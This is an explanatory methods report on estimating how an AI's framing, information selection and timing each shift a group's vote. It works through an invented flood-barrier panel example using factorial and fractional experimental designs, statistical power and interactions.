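# Separating the effects of framing, information selection and timing in an AI's influence on group decisions

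## What does it mean to split an AI's influence into channels?

An AI system that briefs a group before a vote, or answers its questions during the discussion, can change what the group decides. The change may come partly from how the AI words things (framing), partly from which facts it includes (selection), and partly from when those facts reach the group (timing). Splitting the AI's influence into these channels means estimating how much of the change each one accounts for. The methods come mostly from research on persuasion and from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect.

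Some groups of citizens already work with such systems. A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected residents, who hear experts, discuss a public question and recommend an answer. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens’ Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes an assembly in a mid-sized German municipality where participants could put questions to a chatbot at any time. The chatbot's database held the information the experts had provided. In an early test described in *How AI could help citizens’ assemblies make well-informed decisions*, Mowbray had ChatGPT write the briefing material itself. She found its text on assisted dying a helpful summary of the ethical and legal considerations. But ChatGPT supplied no case studies or personal testimony, and assembly participants do much of their reasoning with personal stories.

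### Three changes to one briefing

In an invented case, a river town convenes many panels of 25 residents, and each panel votes on whether the town should pay for a flood barrier. For some panels, an AI writes the briefing and answers questions through the day. For the others, the town's staff do both jobs. The AI and the staff work from the same engineering study, but the AI does three things differently.

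The study estimates that, without the barrier, a severe flood would reach 300 of the town's 1,000 riverside homes. The staff write that 700 of the 1,000 homes would stay dry, while the AI writes that 300 of the 1,000 would flood. Readers can work out either statement from the other, so the panels have the same fact in different words, and any effect on the vote comes from framing. *Framing Matters* (2026), a paper on framing in the decisions of language models, likewise treats framing as a change in presentation that leaves the underlying facts the same. It also criticises existing work on language models for mixing framing with changes in the facts.

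The barrier would cost €2 million a year to maintain. The staff include this figure, but the AI leaves it out of the briefing and its answers, which is selection. The omission changes what the panel knows, and rewording the remaining sentences cannot restore the missing fact. Even so, omissions are often called framing. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), for instance, examines the "framing changes" that a large language model (LLM) introduces when it summarises a text, and notes that a model can alter, omit or add information during a task. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) presents a formal model that separates what a sender discloses from how the sender phrases it.

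Timing concerns facts that every panel gets. The engineers expect the barrier to hold back nine in ten severe floods. The staff put this estimate in the morning briefing, while the AI gives it, word for word, in an answer a few minutes before the vote. Such a delay might matter. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), AI agents discussed a shared budget, each on behalf of a persona with its own spending preferences, and the final budget was closer to the preferences of personas whose agents spoke later. Those agents were software, so the finding is at most a hint about how timing would affect 25 residents in a hall.

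The three channels describe the AI's output, whether or not the AI favours the barrier. A model with no aim could leave out the same information by summarising carelessly.

### The total effect depends on the comparison

Let $Y$ stand for a panel's decision, with $Y = 1$ if the majority votes to fund the barrier and $Y = 0$ if it does not. Each panel has two potential outcomes, meaning the decisions that it would reach under each condition, whether or not that condition ever occurs. Write $Y_i(1)$ for the decision that panel $i$ would reach with the AI, and $Y_i(0)$ for the decision that it would reach with the staff. If the two differ, the AI makes a difference to that panel. Nobody can observe both, because the panel votes once, after one briefing. Researchers therefore estimate an average over panels, the total effect:

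$$\text{total effect} = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$$

Here $E$ means the average over all the panels. If the town assigns the briefings at random, the panels in the two conditions are alike on average, and the difference between their voting records estimates the total effect. If 64% of panels fund the barrier with the AI and 40% do so with the staff, the total effect is 24 percentage points. The AI could produce this effect by winning over 24 panels in every hundred and losing none, or by winning over 30 and losing 6.

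The unit in these formulas is the panel, not the resident. If the town gave the AI's briefing to twelve members of a panel and the staff's briefing to the other thirteen, someone would soon mention the maintenance cost, and each person's vote would depend on what other members had read. Giving the whole panel one briefing keeps the two conditions separate but requires many panels.

An earlier vote by the same people is a poor substitute for the comparison condition. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun previewed an experiment planned for August 2026 in *국민연금 개혁안 토론에 ‘인간과 AI의 협업’···시민 250명과 함께하는 ‘정책실험’*. About 250 citizens would vote on three pension reforms, then vote again later. Between the votes, they would see an AI's analysis of the reasons participants had given and have another discussion with the experts. Any shift between the votes would therefore mix the effects of the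 AI and the discussion. To separate them, the organisers would need a group that has the discussion without the AI, and the article mentions none.

A channel share is the percentage of the total effect credited to one channel. Because the total effect is a difference between the AI and a comparison, the share can change when the comparison changes, even if the AI does exactly the same thing. In a simple case where the effects of the AI's three departures from the staff briefing add up, the wording might contribute 6 points, the missing maintenance cost 12 and the late estimate 6. If the staff had forgotten the maintenance cost too, more of their panels would fund the barrier, and the AI's omission would no longer contribute to the difference.

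| Comparison condition | Panels that fund the barrier in it | Total effect of the AI | Framing | Selection | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff briefing with the maintenance cost | 40% | 24 points | 6 points (25%) | 12 points (50%) | 6 points (25%) |
| Staff briefing without the maintenance cost | 52% | 12 points | 6 points (50%) | 0 points (0%) | 6 points (50%) |

The same AI output gets half its influence from selection in one row and none in the other. Both rows are correct because they compare the output with different briefings, so a claim that "half of the AI's influence is selection" has no meaning unless it specifies the comparison briefing.

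The town could also compare the AI with no briefing at all. That comparison gives a total effect, but no share of it can be assigned to framing, because a panel without a briefing has no set of facts that the AI could have worded differently. Whether an AI summary in web search influences policy support also depends on the comparison. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that the presence of an AI summary, compared with no summary, shifted users' attitudes, behavioural intentions and support for policies. The placement of the summary had a significant effect on attitudes only.

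For a town deciding whether to let an AI write its briefings, the sensible comparison is probably whatever it would use otherwise. One suitable option is the briefing material from deliberative polls, which measure opinion after a sample of citizens has discussed an issue. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that organisers of these polls give participants balanced briefing materials as a common starting point. Someone has to judge what wording and facts count as balanced, so a published share should come with the text of the comparison briefing.

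### Features of the output and processes in the room

So far "channel" has meant a feature of the AI's output. Researchers also use the word, or near-synonyms such as "pathway" and "mechanism", for changes in the participants or their discussion, such as growing more worried about flooding or spending less time on costs. An experimenter can assign a sentence to a panel but can't assign a level of worry. They can only measure worry or try to influence it, and the attempt may also change other things.

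O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, traced much confusion in persuasion research to this ambiguity. He distinguished three kinds of claim, which the flood barrier example can illustrate. The first is that more worried panels are more likely to vote for the barrier, which relates a psychological state to the outcome and leaves open what caused the worry. The second is that the "300 would flood" sentence raises the vote, which relates a message feature to the outcome. The third and most ambitious is that the sentence raises the vote by raising worry. This claim needs evidence on each link, and O'Keefe found that researchers studying guilt appeals had often collected data on the link from guilt to persuasion but never reported it.

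O'Keefe's sharper complaint was that some researchers had defined a "strong fear appeal" as a message that arouses a lot of fear. A study using that definition can establish that frightened people are easier to persuade, but not how to write a frightening message, because it never identifies the words that cause the fear. O'Keefe recommended defining message variables by their intrinsic features, and framing, selection and timing are defined this way. Anyone can check whether the AI wrote "300 would flood" by reading the briefing, and the answer doesn't depend on whether participants noticed.

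The two senses would be interchangeable if each feature worked through its own process. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) gives an example. Suppose a trial shows that giving up smoking prevents heart attacks, and doctors want to know how much of the benefit has nothing to do with blood pressure. The usual approach is to imagine people who smoke but keep the blood pressure they would have had as non-smokers, and ordinarily no experiment can put a person in both states. The paper instead splits the cigarette into nicotine and everything else. A future trial could hand out nicotine-free cigarettes. If nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins don't affect blood pressure, then comparing nicotine-free cigarettes with not smoking answers the original question.

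A briefing is unlikely to meet those two conditions. The alarming sentence would have to affect the vote only through worry, and the omitted cost and the late estimate would have to leave worry unchanged. But a panel that doesn't know about the maintenance bill has more time to talk about flooded kitchens, and may well end the day more worried as a result. The share of the total effect that runs through worry then differs from the share due to framing, so a study that estimates one has not estimated the other. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms. It separates the effects of a treatment's components from the direct and indirect effects that researchers define using a mediator, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome.

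When the channels are features of the AI's output, researchers can separate their effects with a factorial experiment. They randomly assign groups to every combination of wording, facts and timing, which makes eight conditions if there are two versions of each. For channels that are processes, researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how much of an effect passes through a measured change in belief or discussion.

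In the town's two-condition trial, every AI panel got all three changes and every staff panel got none, so the trial can measure the 24-point difference but not how much each feature contributed to it. A factorial experiment would vary the features separately. Drug trials have the same limitation. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) formally states that all the components of a treatment take the same value in a two-arm trial, although later studies could in principle set them separately.

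Setting them separately is hard with text. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) points out that analysts can usually randomise only whole texts, but want to know the effects of features within them. If the town sorted existing flood briefings into alarming and reassuring and handed them out at random, it would learn the effect of receiving an alarming document, but alarming documents may also be longer or cite more damage. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes the effect of documents that carry a feature from the effect of the feature itself. A simple difference in averages is enough to estimate the first, but the second requires separating the feature from everything else in the text, for instance by writing pairs of briefings that differ only in that feature.

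### Different faults need different repairs

A briefing that never changed anyone's mind would be useless, so an effect on the vote is not in itself a fault. But where a town does find fault with its AI, the remedy depends on which feature is to blame. An editor who knows nothing about flood defences can fix slanted wording by printing both forms of the figure side by side. Noticing that the maintenance cost is missing takes someone who knows the subject, because nothing in the text points to it. In a deliberative poll on how AI should interact with its users, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) directed in collaboration with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, and participants could question experts in plenary sessions. The organisers can fix bad timing without an editor or an expert, by moving the engineers' estimate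 to the morning or ruling that no new fact may arrive in the last half hour.

From the first row of the table, the town would know that neutral wording alone removes 6 of the 24 points and that restoring the maintenance cost removes 12. It would be less sure what to do if it learned only that half of the effect occurs through worry. It could ask facilitators to watch for alarm in the discussion, or consider alarm as an explanation if a rewritten briefing failed to change the vote, but it still would not know which sentence to edit.

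## How does a factorial experiment separate the channels?

To separate the effects of the AI's three changes, the town writes a briefing for each of the eight combinations of wording, facts and timing, and draws lots to decide which panel gets which. Statisticians call each thing the town varies a factor, and the arrangement a 2×2×2, or 2³, factorial design. We assume for now that the town can change one factor without disturbing the other two, although this is harder with text than it sounds.

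The earlier trial recorded only whether a panel funded the barrier. The factorial experiment instead measures the panel's support level, the percentage of its 25 members who vote for the barrier. When about half of the panels fund the barrier, the yes-or-no decision has a standard deviation of about 50 points, while support levels might have one of 15, so an experiment that measured decisions would need roughly eleven times as many panels for the same precision. However, a rise in support doesn't always change a decision, since a panel that goes from 10 votes to 12 still rejects the barrier.

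In the table, F means that the briefing uses the AI's framing, S its selection and T its timing. The support levels are invented, and for now they stand for the true averages, without sampling error.

| Condition | Flood risk | Maintenance cost | Engineers' estimate | Mean support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the staff's briefing) | 700 stay dry | Included | Morning | 40% |
| F | 300 would flood | Included | Morning | 44% |
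| S | 700 stay dry | Left out | Morning | 48% |
| T | 700 stay dry | Included | Just before the vote | 42% |
| FS | 300 would flood | Left out | Morning | 60% |
| FT | 300 would flood | Included | Just before the vote | 46% |
| ST | 700 stay dry | Left out | Just before the vote | 54% |
| FST (the AI's briefing) | 300 would flood | Left out | Just before the vote | 70% |

The total effect is the last row minus the first, or 30 points. It isn't comparable with the 24 points in the earlier trial, because that trial counted panels that funded the barrier.

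### Main effects

The main effect of framing is the average of the four conditions with the AI's wording minus the average of the four with the staff's wording:

$$\frac{44+60+46+70}{4} - \frac{40+48+42+54}{4} = 55 - 46 = 9$$

The same calculation for selection gives 58 − 43 = 15 points, and for timing 53 − 48 = 5 points.

The comparison is fair because the other factors balance out. Half of the panels with each wording, the AI's or the staff's, never hear about the maintenance cost, so the missing cost can't explain the 9 points. The design also uses the panels more efficiently than separate experiments would. If 240 panels take part, all 240 contribute to each of the three main effects, with 120 on either side of the comparison. If the town ran a separate experiment on each factor with a third of the panels, each comparison would have 40 on either side.

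An effect that averages 9 points can still vary a lot, though. The AI's wording adds 4 points when it is the only change to the staff's briefing, but 16 when the briefing already has the AI's other two changes.

| Factor switched on | Neither other factor on | One other factor on | Both others on | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 4 | 12 (with S), 4 (with T) | 16 | 9 |
| Selection | 8 | 16 (with F), 12 (with T) | 24 | 15 |
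| Timing | 2 | 2 (with F), 6 (with S) | 10 | 5 |

### Interactions, and the missing point

An interaction measures how much one factor's effect changes when another factor is switched on. When the estimate comes in the morning, the AI's wording adds 4 points if the briefing includes the maintenance cost and 12 if it doesn't, a difference of 8. When the estimate comes late, the wording adds 4 and 16 points, a difference of 12. The two-way interaction between framing and selection is the average of these differences, 10 points. Perhaps a panel that knows about the €2 million annual cost weighs it against the picture of 300 flooded homes.

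The interaction is the same when calculated from the effect of selection, since leaving out the cost adds 10 points on average with the staff's wording and 20 with the AI's. It therefore belongs to framing and selection jointly, and the data give no basis for attributing it to either one alone. By the same method, the interaction between selection and timing is 6 points, and the interaction between framing and timing is 2.

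There is also a three-way interaction of 4 points, because the framing-selection interaction was 8 points with the morning estimate and 12 with the late one. Starting from either of the other two pairs of channels gives the same result.

The three main effects add up to 9 + 15 + 5 = 29 points, one short of the total effect. To see where the last point comes from, write $f$, $s$ and $t$ for the three factors and give each the value −½ for the staff's version and +½ for the AI's. This equation then reproduces all eight rows of the table:

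$$\text{support} = 50.5 + 9f + 15s + 5t + 10fs + 6st + 2ft + 4fst$$

The product of any two factors is ¼ in both the AI's briefing and the staff's, because the staff's two negative values multiply to a positive. The two-way interactions therefore raise the result for both briefings by the same 4.5 points and cancel in the difference. The product of all three factors is +⅛ in the AI's briefing and −⅛ in the staff's, so the three-way interaction contributes a quarter of its size to the difference, which accounts for the missing point.

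Interactions matter here, even though the main effects add up to 29 of the 30 points. If the town started from the staff's briefing and made each change alone, it would see gains of 4, 8 and 2 points, less than half of the total. The main effects add up to nearly 30 only because each one is an average that includes conditions where the other changes are already present and increase its effect. Dividing the 30 points among the channels therefore requires a further rule for crediting the interactions.

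### What the lottery buys

In practice nobody knows the eight true averages, so researchers have to estimate the effects. For decades they did this, mostly in agriculture and industry, by fitting a linear model and defining the effects as its coefficients. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, argued that a researcher should first define the effect from the scientific question and the actual units, and only then choose an estimator. A linear model also hides differences in how strongly the treatment affects each unit, which may be tolerable in a factory with nearly identical parts but less so with people.

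They start instead from potential outcomes. Each panel $i$ has eight of them, one for every briefing $z$, and the experiment reveals one. The effect of framing on that panel is the average of its four potential outcomes with the AI's wording minus the average of the other four. For $K$ factors, every factorial effect has the same form:

$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{2^{K-1}} \sum_{z} g(z)\, Y_i(z)$$

Here $g(z)$ is +1 for half of the briefings and −1 for the other half. For a main effect, the sign depends on that factor's setting, and for an interaction, it is the product of the signs of the factors involved. Averaging $\tau_i$ over all the panels gives the quantity the researcher wants.

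If the town assigns the briefings completely at random, it can estimate every factorial effect without bias by using the observed averages in place of the unknown ones, even if the wording moves some panels by 20 points and others not at all. Dasgupta and colleagues simulated an experiment with two factors and 20 units, setting the true main effects at 3 and 2 and the true interaction at 0. One random assignment produced estimates of 2.98, 1.74 and 0.36.

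The result still rests on two conditions that randomisation can't guarantee. Each panel's outcome must depend only on its own briefing, and each of the eight briefings must be delivered the same way to every panel that receives it. The first condition fails if members of different panels compare notes over lunch. The second fails if "just before the vote" means five minutes in one hall and forty in another. Using the whole panel as the experimental unit helps with the first condition.

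When an effect differs between panels, the usual confidence intervals are somewhat too wide. The exact variance of an estimate subtracts a term for this variation. That term can't be estimated from data, because no one can observe the same panel under two briefings, so the usual variance estimate leaves it out. If all eight potential outcomes vary equally across panels and any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, the formula in the paper implies intervals only about 3% wider than necessary.

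The normal approximation behind such intervals may be poor for a town with few panels, so the paper also extends the statistician R. A. Fisher's test. The researcher starts from a hypothesis that fixes the effects for every panel, such as "no briefing changes any panel's vote". Under that hypothesis, a panel's seven unseen outcomes all equal the observed one. The researcher can then reshuffle the panels among the briefings thousands of times and count how often the shuffled data produce an effect as large as the observed effect.

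### What 240 panels can detect

Suppose the town runs 240 panels, 30 for each briefing, and support varies between panels with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of a main effect, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is then 2 × 15/√240 ≈ 1.9 points. A two-way interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on half of the panels, so its standard error is twice as large, about 3.9 points. The standard error of the three-way interaction is twice as large again, about 7.7 points.

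By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Power is the chance that an experiment produces a significant estimate of a real effect.

| Effect | True size | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 9 | 1.9 | over 99% |
| Selection | 15 | 1.9 | over 99% |
| Timing | 5 | 1.9 | 73% |
| Framing × selection | 10 | 3.9 | 73% |
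| Selection × timing | 6 | 3.9 | 34% |
| Framing × timing | 2 | 3.9 | 8% |
| Three-way | 4 | 7.7 | 8% |

The experiment has a good chance of detecting all the main effects, though its power for timing is slightly below the usual target of 80%. Among the interactions, it has a good chance of detecting only the one between framing and selection, because that interaction is larger than the main effect of framing. For 80% power, the town would need 784 panels to detect the selection-timing interaction and 7,056 panels, or about 176,000 residents, to detect the framing-timing interaction.

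Recruiting bigger panels would do little to solve this. If each of a panel's 25 members decided by tossing a coin, the panel's support level would have a standard deviation of 10 points. The rest of the variation behind the 15-point standard deviation comes from things that members of a panel share, such as one persuasive neighbour, and adding seats doesn't average those away. Doubling the panels' size to 50 would reduce the standard error of a main effect from 1.9 to about 1.7, while using the same number of residents to fill 480 panels of 25 would reduce it to 1.4. Treating the 6,000 residents as separate observations would be worse, because it would give a standard error of 1.3 and make the experiment look more precise than it is.

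### Why an interaction may need 16 times the sample

Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) gives a rule of thumb for this problem. The interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect. If it is also half as large, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so raising the interaction's ratio to match the main effect's takes 4² = 16 times the sample.

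Gelman applied this to a study with 80% power to detect its main effect, which means the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. An interaction half that size is only 0.7 of its own standard errors from zero, so the study has 10% power to detect it. A significant result would also be misleading, because only a large overestimate can reach significance. In Gelman's simulation, the significant estimates were on average over three times the true interaction. The flood experiment would have the same problem with the interaction between framing and timing. The true interaction is 2 points, but significantly positive estimates of it would average about 9.

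The factor of 16 applies when the interaction is half the size of the main effect. Gelman's 2023 follow-up, also titled *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, gives examples for a treatment whose average effect is 20. If the effect is 15 in one group and 25 in another, the interaction is 10 and the factor is 16. With effects of 10 and 30 the factor drops to 4, and with 0 and 40 the interaction is no harder to estimate than the main effect. Gelman considers the first pattern a reasonable default. It may be a poor one for briefings, since a missing fact could easily determine whether an alarming sentence has any effect. In the invented numbers, the framing-selection interaction needs only about 3 times the sample needed for the main effect of framing, but a town can't know how large its own interaction is before it runs the experiment.

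Papers differ in how they scale interactions. Dasgupta and colleagues divide all effects by the same number, so their two-way interaction is half of the difference between differences. On that scale, the framing-selection interaction is 5 points with a standard error of 1.9, the same standard error as a main effect. The power is still 73%, because the effect and its standard error are both halved.

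### What goes wrong when researchers drop the interactions

Faced with interactions that they can't estimate well, many researchers leave them out of the analysis. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, examined how often this happens and how much depends on it. With two factors, and with 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the two competing models are:

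$$\text{long: } Y = a + b_1F + b_2S + b_3FS + e \qquad \text{short: } Y = k + k_1F + k_2S + e$$

The coefficient $b_1$ is the effect of framing when selection is off, while $k_1$ mixes that effect with the effect of framing when selection is on. If the interaction $b_3$ is zero, the two coefficients measure the same effect, and the short model estimates it more precisely. Otherwise they differ. In the four flood conditions with the morning estimate, $b_1$ is 4 points and $k_1$ is 8, so reporting 8 as the effect of rewording the staff's briefing would overstate it by a factor of two.

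Muralidharan and colleagues found 27 factorial experiments published in the top five economics journals between 2007 and 2017. Nineteen of them used the short model, which leaves out the interactions between treatments. With the interactions included, more than half of the results from those 19 experiments were no longer statistically significant.

That figure is worrying, but a result can lose significance even when the effect is real, so it doesn't mean that more than half of the results were false. In the full flood experiment, the short model estimates the effect of framing at 9 points with a standard error of 1.9, and would almost always find it significant. The long model estimates the effect of framing alone, which is 4 points, from just the 60 panels with neither of the AI's other changes. Its standard error is 3.9, so it would find the effect significant only about 18% of the time,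 even though framing raises support in every setting in this example. The loss of significance shows that an experiment was too small to support a claim about one treatment on its own, which is often the claim the paper made.

In *(What) Should you do (with) experiments with factorial designs?*, World Bank economist Berk Özler warns against testing the interaction first and dropping it from the analysis if it isn't significant. He cites calculations by Muralidharan and colleagues in which this procedure finds nonexistent effects 12% to 36% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, even when the interaction is modest. This happens because the test for the interaction has low power. The flood experiment would miss its 6-point interaction between selection and timing about two times in three, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that there is no interaction.

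If a researcher wants to know what each treatment does by itself, Muralidharan and colleagues recommend leaving the interaction cells empty, so that nobody gets more than one treatment and no interaction can bias the estimates. Özler notes that with two treatments, precision is best when about 42% of the sample is in the control group and 29% gets each treatment. With three treatments, the same reasoning puts about 37% of the panels in the control group and 21% in each treatment group, which would lower the standard error for the effect of framing alone from 3.9 points to 2.6.

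This design would leave the AI's real briefing out of the experiment, because that briefing makes all three changes. The town would learn that the separate changes have effects of 4, 8 and 2 points, but it wouldn't find out that making all three together has an effect of 30 points.

A town that already uses the AI might do better to ask a much smaller question. Özler describes organisations that are committed to one programme and want to know if an addition improves it. He sometimes advises them to do without an untreated control group, though he has never persuaded anyone to do so. The town could similarly give half of the panels the AI's briefing and the other half the same briefing with the maintenance cost restored. According to the table, support would fall from 70% to 46%. That 24-point drop is the effect of fixing the omission alone, and the town could not have predicted it from the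 main effect of 15 points or the 8 points from the staff's briefing.

If panels meet in batches over several months, the town could also adapt the design as it goes. Özler describes experiments that start with every combination, use an algorithm to assign more of the later participants to the promising ones, and finish with a larger evaluation of those that remain. In his setting, "promising" means better for the participants. An algorithm that favoured high support for the barrier would select for the most persuasive briefing, so a town that wants to measure influence would need a different objective, such as reducing uncertainty about a particular interaction.

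### A main effect depends on the mix of conditions

Sometimes the averaged effect is the right one to report. Özler describes an experiment that varied both the counselling on contraceptives and their price. Nobody knew the best price, so the effect of counselling averaged over all the prices was worth reporting, provided that readers understood what it was. He suggests estimating it with the long model after centring price (subtracting its mean). The coefficient on counselling then gives the averaged effect, and the model still estimates the interaction separately.

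How the factors are coded affects what their coefficients mean. If they are coded 0 and 1 and the model includes interactions, the coefficient for framing is its effect when the other factors are off. A commenter on Gelman's follow-up describes a hospital study in which this led to a misreading. The study concluded that leadership mattered for learning from safety incidents, and mattered more in small hospitals. By the commenter's reading, the coefficients implied an effect in small hospitals and roughly none in large ones.

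But the averaged effect is an average over a mix of conditions that the experimenter chose. In the flood experiment, half of the panels miss the maintenance cost and half get the late estimate, and there's no reason to think that a real AI would leave out costs exactly half the time. Let $q_S$ be the proportion of briefings with the AI's selection and $q_T$ the proportion with its timing, and suppose that the two occur independently. The average effect of the AI's wording is then

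$$4 + 8q_S + 4q_Sq_T$$

When both proportions are one half, this gives the earlier figure of 9 points. If an AI left out the cost in one briefing in ten and delayed the estimate in one in ten, the average effect of its wording would be 4.8 points. If it did each nine times out of ten, the effect would be 14.4 points. Two towns could therefore report very different main effects for the same alarming sentence even if their results matched in all eight conditions.

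To correct for this without extra panels, the town can weight the eight averages according to how often each combination occurs in the AI's actual briefings. The weights then reflect any tendency for omissions and alarming wording to occur together. Someone has to read a sample of those briefings and count how often each combination appears. The reweighted estimate will be less precise if few panels received the combination that is most common in practice.

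### Saving on conditions with a fractional design

Writing eight briefings and convening enough panels for each is expensive, so a town might want to use only four. A fractional factorial design uses a chosen subset of the combinations. Pashley and Bind (2019), in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*, explain how to construct one. To build half of a three-factor design, a researcher codes each factor's two settings as −1 and +1, lists the four combinations of the first two factors, and sets the third factor to the product of the first two.

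For the flood briefings, the rule keeps F, S, T and FST. Each factor is on in two of the four briefings and off in the other two. But the column of settings for timing is identical to the column that defines the framing-selection interaction, so no calculation can separate the two effects. Statisticians call this confounding. The design also confounds framing with the selection-timing interaction, and selection with the framing-timing interaction.

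In the retained half of the invented data, the two briefings with late timing average (42 + 70)/2 = 56, and the two with morning timing average (44 + 48)/2 = 46. Late timing therefore seems to add 10 points, twice its main effect. If the town had used the other four briefings (None, FS, FT and ST), both averages would have been 50, and timing would have seemed to have no effect.

| Effect | All eight briefings | F, S, T and FST only | None, FS, FT and ST only |
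|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Selection | 15 | 16 | 14 |
| Timing | 5 | 10 | 0 |

A half-sized design can estimate the main effects reliably if the two-way interactions are negligible. A town worried that an AI's omissions strengthen the effect of its wording already suspects that one of these interactions matters. If it does, adding more panels would make the estimates more precise without correcting their bias.

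Pashley and Bind used fractions for a different reason. They wanted to estimate the effects of four pesticides on body mass index from American health survey data, where some combinations of exposures may be so rare that no one in the data has them. Their approach treats the data as if they came from a fractional experiment, which at least makes the confounding explicit. A regression without interactions would also produce estimates, but it would fill in the missing combinations using assumptions that are hard to see. A town that tried to learn from old AI briefings instead of running an experiment would face the same gaps if, say, the AI had left out a cost only when it also used alarming wording. Because the briefings were not randomised, the town would also have to find panels that were comparable in other respects.

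Fractions are more useful when there are more factors. Suppose the town adds a fourth, such as whether the AI cites its sources, and sets its level in each briefing to the product of the other three. The town still needs only eight briefings, and each main effect is confounded with a three-way interaction, which researchers are usually more willing to assume is small. But the two-way interactions are confounded in pairs. The town could no longer tell whether leaving out the maintenance cost strengthens the effect of the alarming wording or citing sources strengthens the effect of the late estimate.

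## Can wording, facts and timing be changed one at a time?

The factorial experiment assumed that the town can change one factor without changing the others. For wording, the standard example is the disease problem from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to imagine an outbreak that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain option and 78% gambled (Fisher, 2020).

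If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die. On the standard interpretation, the certain option therefore lost 50 points of support only because the wording changed.

### Does "200 saved" mean exactly 200?

Psychologist David Mandel disputes that the two groups had the same facts. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, he argues that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second, and it is sensible to choose differently in the two versions. Mandel gave people a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region and asked how they had understood the number. Of those asked, 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most".

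Mandel also reported that the framing effect disappeared when he put "exactly" in front of the numbers. Data Colada repeated the comparison and still found a framing effect with "exactly", so the "at least" reading probably does not explain the whole effect.

The town doesn't have to settle that dispute, which is mostly about whether people choose irrationally. It needs to know whether its two wordings leave residents with the same beliefs about the flood, and Mandel's survey suggests they may not. If residents read each number as "at least", "700 of the 1,000 homes would stay dry" means 300 or fewer would flood, while "300 of the 1,000 would flood" means 300 or more. Adding "exactly" would be a poor fix, because no engineer can promise exactly 300. Both briefings could instead print both numbers, but then the town could change little except their order, and the framing effect would probably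 shrink.

Even an unambiguous number can carry extra information. Leong (2017) describes an "information leakage" account of framing, in which listeners learn something relevant from a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions. A resident who reads "300 would flood" may infer that the engineers consider 300 a lot. In the experiment, the wording is chosen at random and doesn't reflect the engineers' opinion, but residents don't know that. Leong also describes a rival account that doesn't involve such an inference, in which people who see beef described as "lean" first recall good things about it and end up recalling more of them.

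The number format can matter too. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* notes that framing effects on risk preferences change when people see the percentage of lives saved instead of the number. If the AI wrote "30% of homes would flood" and the staff wrote "700 homes would stay dry", the comparison would mix the change from loss to gain with the change from percentage to count.

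### Emphasis framing is partly selection

The disease problem is an example of equivalency framing, which describes the same facts in logically equivalent ways. Much of what people call framing in news and politics is emphasis framing, which makes some aspects of an issue more prominent than others. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) uses a broad definition of framing that includes selective emphasis and omission. In one of its examples, a human-written summary reports a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A language model's summary of the same article describes a "growing scandal" over meat products. The word "scandal" changes the tone, but the summary also leaves out the study and the three animals.

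Emphasis can combine framing, selection and timing, as this report defines them. Suppose the AI spends four paragraphs on flood damage and then mentions the maintenance cost in half a line, calling it "modest". If the staff left out the details in those four paragraphs, including them is selection. Putting the cost after them is timing, and calling it "modest" is framing, or arguably a new claim about whether the town can afford it. If the town assigned this whole package as its "framing" factor, the main effect of framing would include some of the effects of selection and timing. Whether emphasis makes people care more about a fact or changes what they believe about it is a separate question about how the group responds.

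### A fact that never arrives has no timing

Timing overlaps with selection because a fact that arrives after the vote might as well have been left out. A fact that the panel never gets also has no time of arrival. The town avoided this problem in its eight briefings by using two different facts: it varied whether to include the maintenance cost and when to give the engineers' estimate. If it wanted to vary both the inclusion and the timing of the maintenance cost, it would have only three distinct briefings:

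| | Morning | Just before the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Cost included | 40% support | 45% support |
| Cost left out | 48% support | No such briefing |

The 48% belongs to the single briefing without the cost, which fits neither column. Copying 48% into the empty cell to complete the table would make timing appear to have a main effect of 2.5 points, half of the 5 points that delaying the cost actually adds. It would also produce an apparent interaction of −5 points, which comes entirely from the copying. The town can report the effect of delaying the cost (5 points) and the effect of never giving it (8 points), but it can't estimate an interaction between them. If it also varied the wording of the cost, there would be five possible briefings instead of eight, because an omitted cost has neither wording nor timing.

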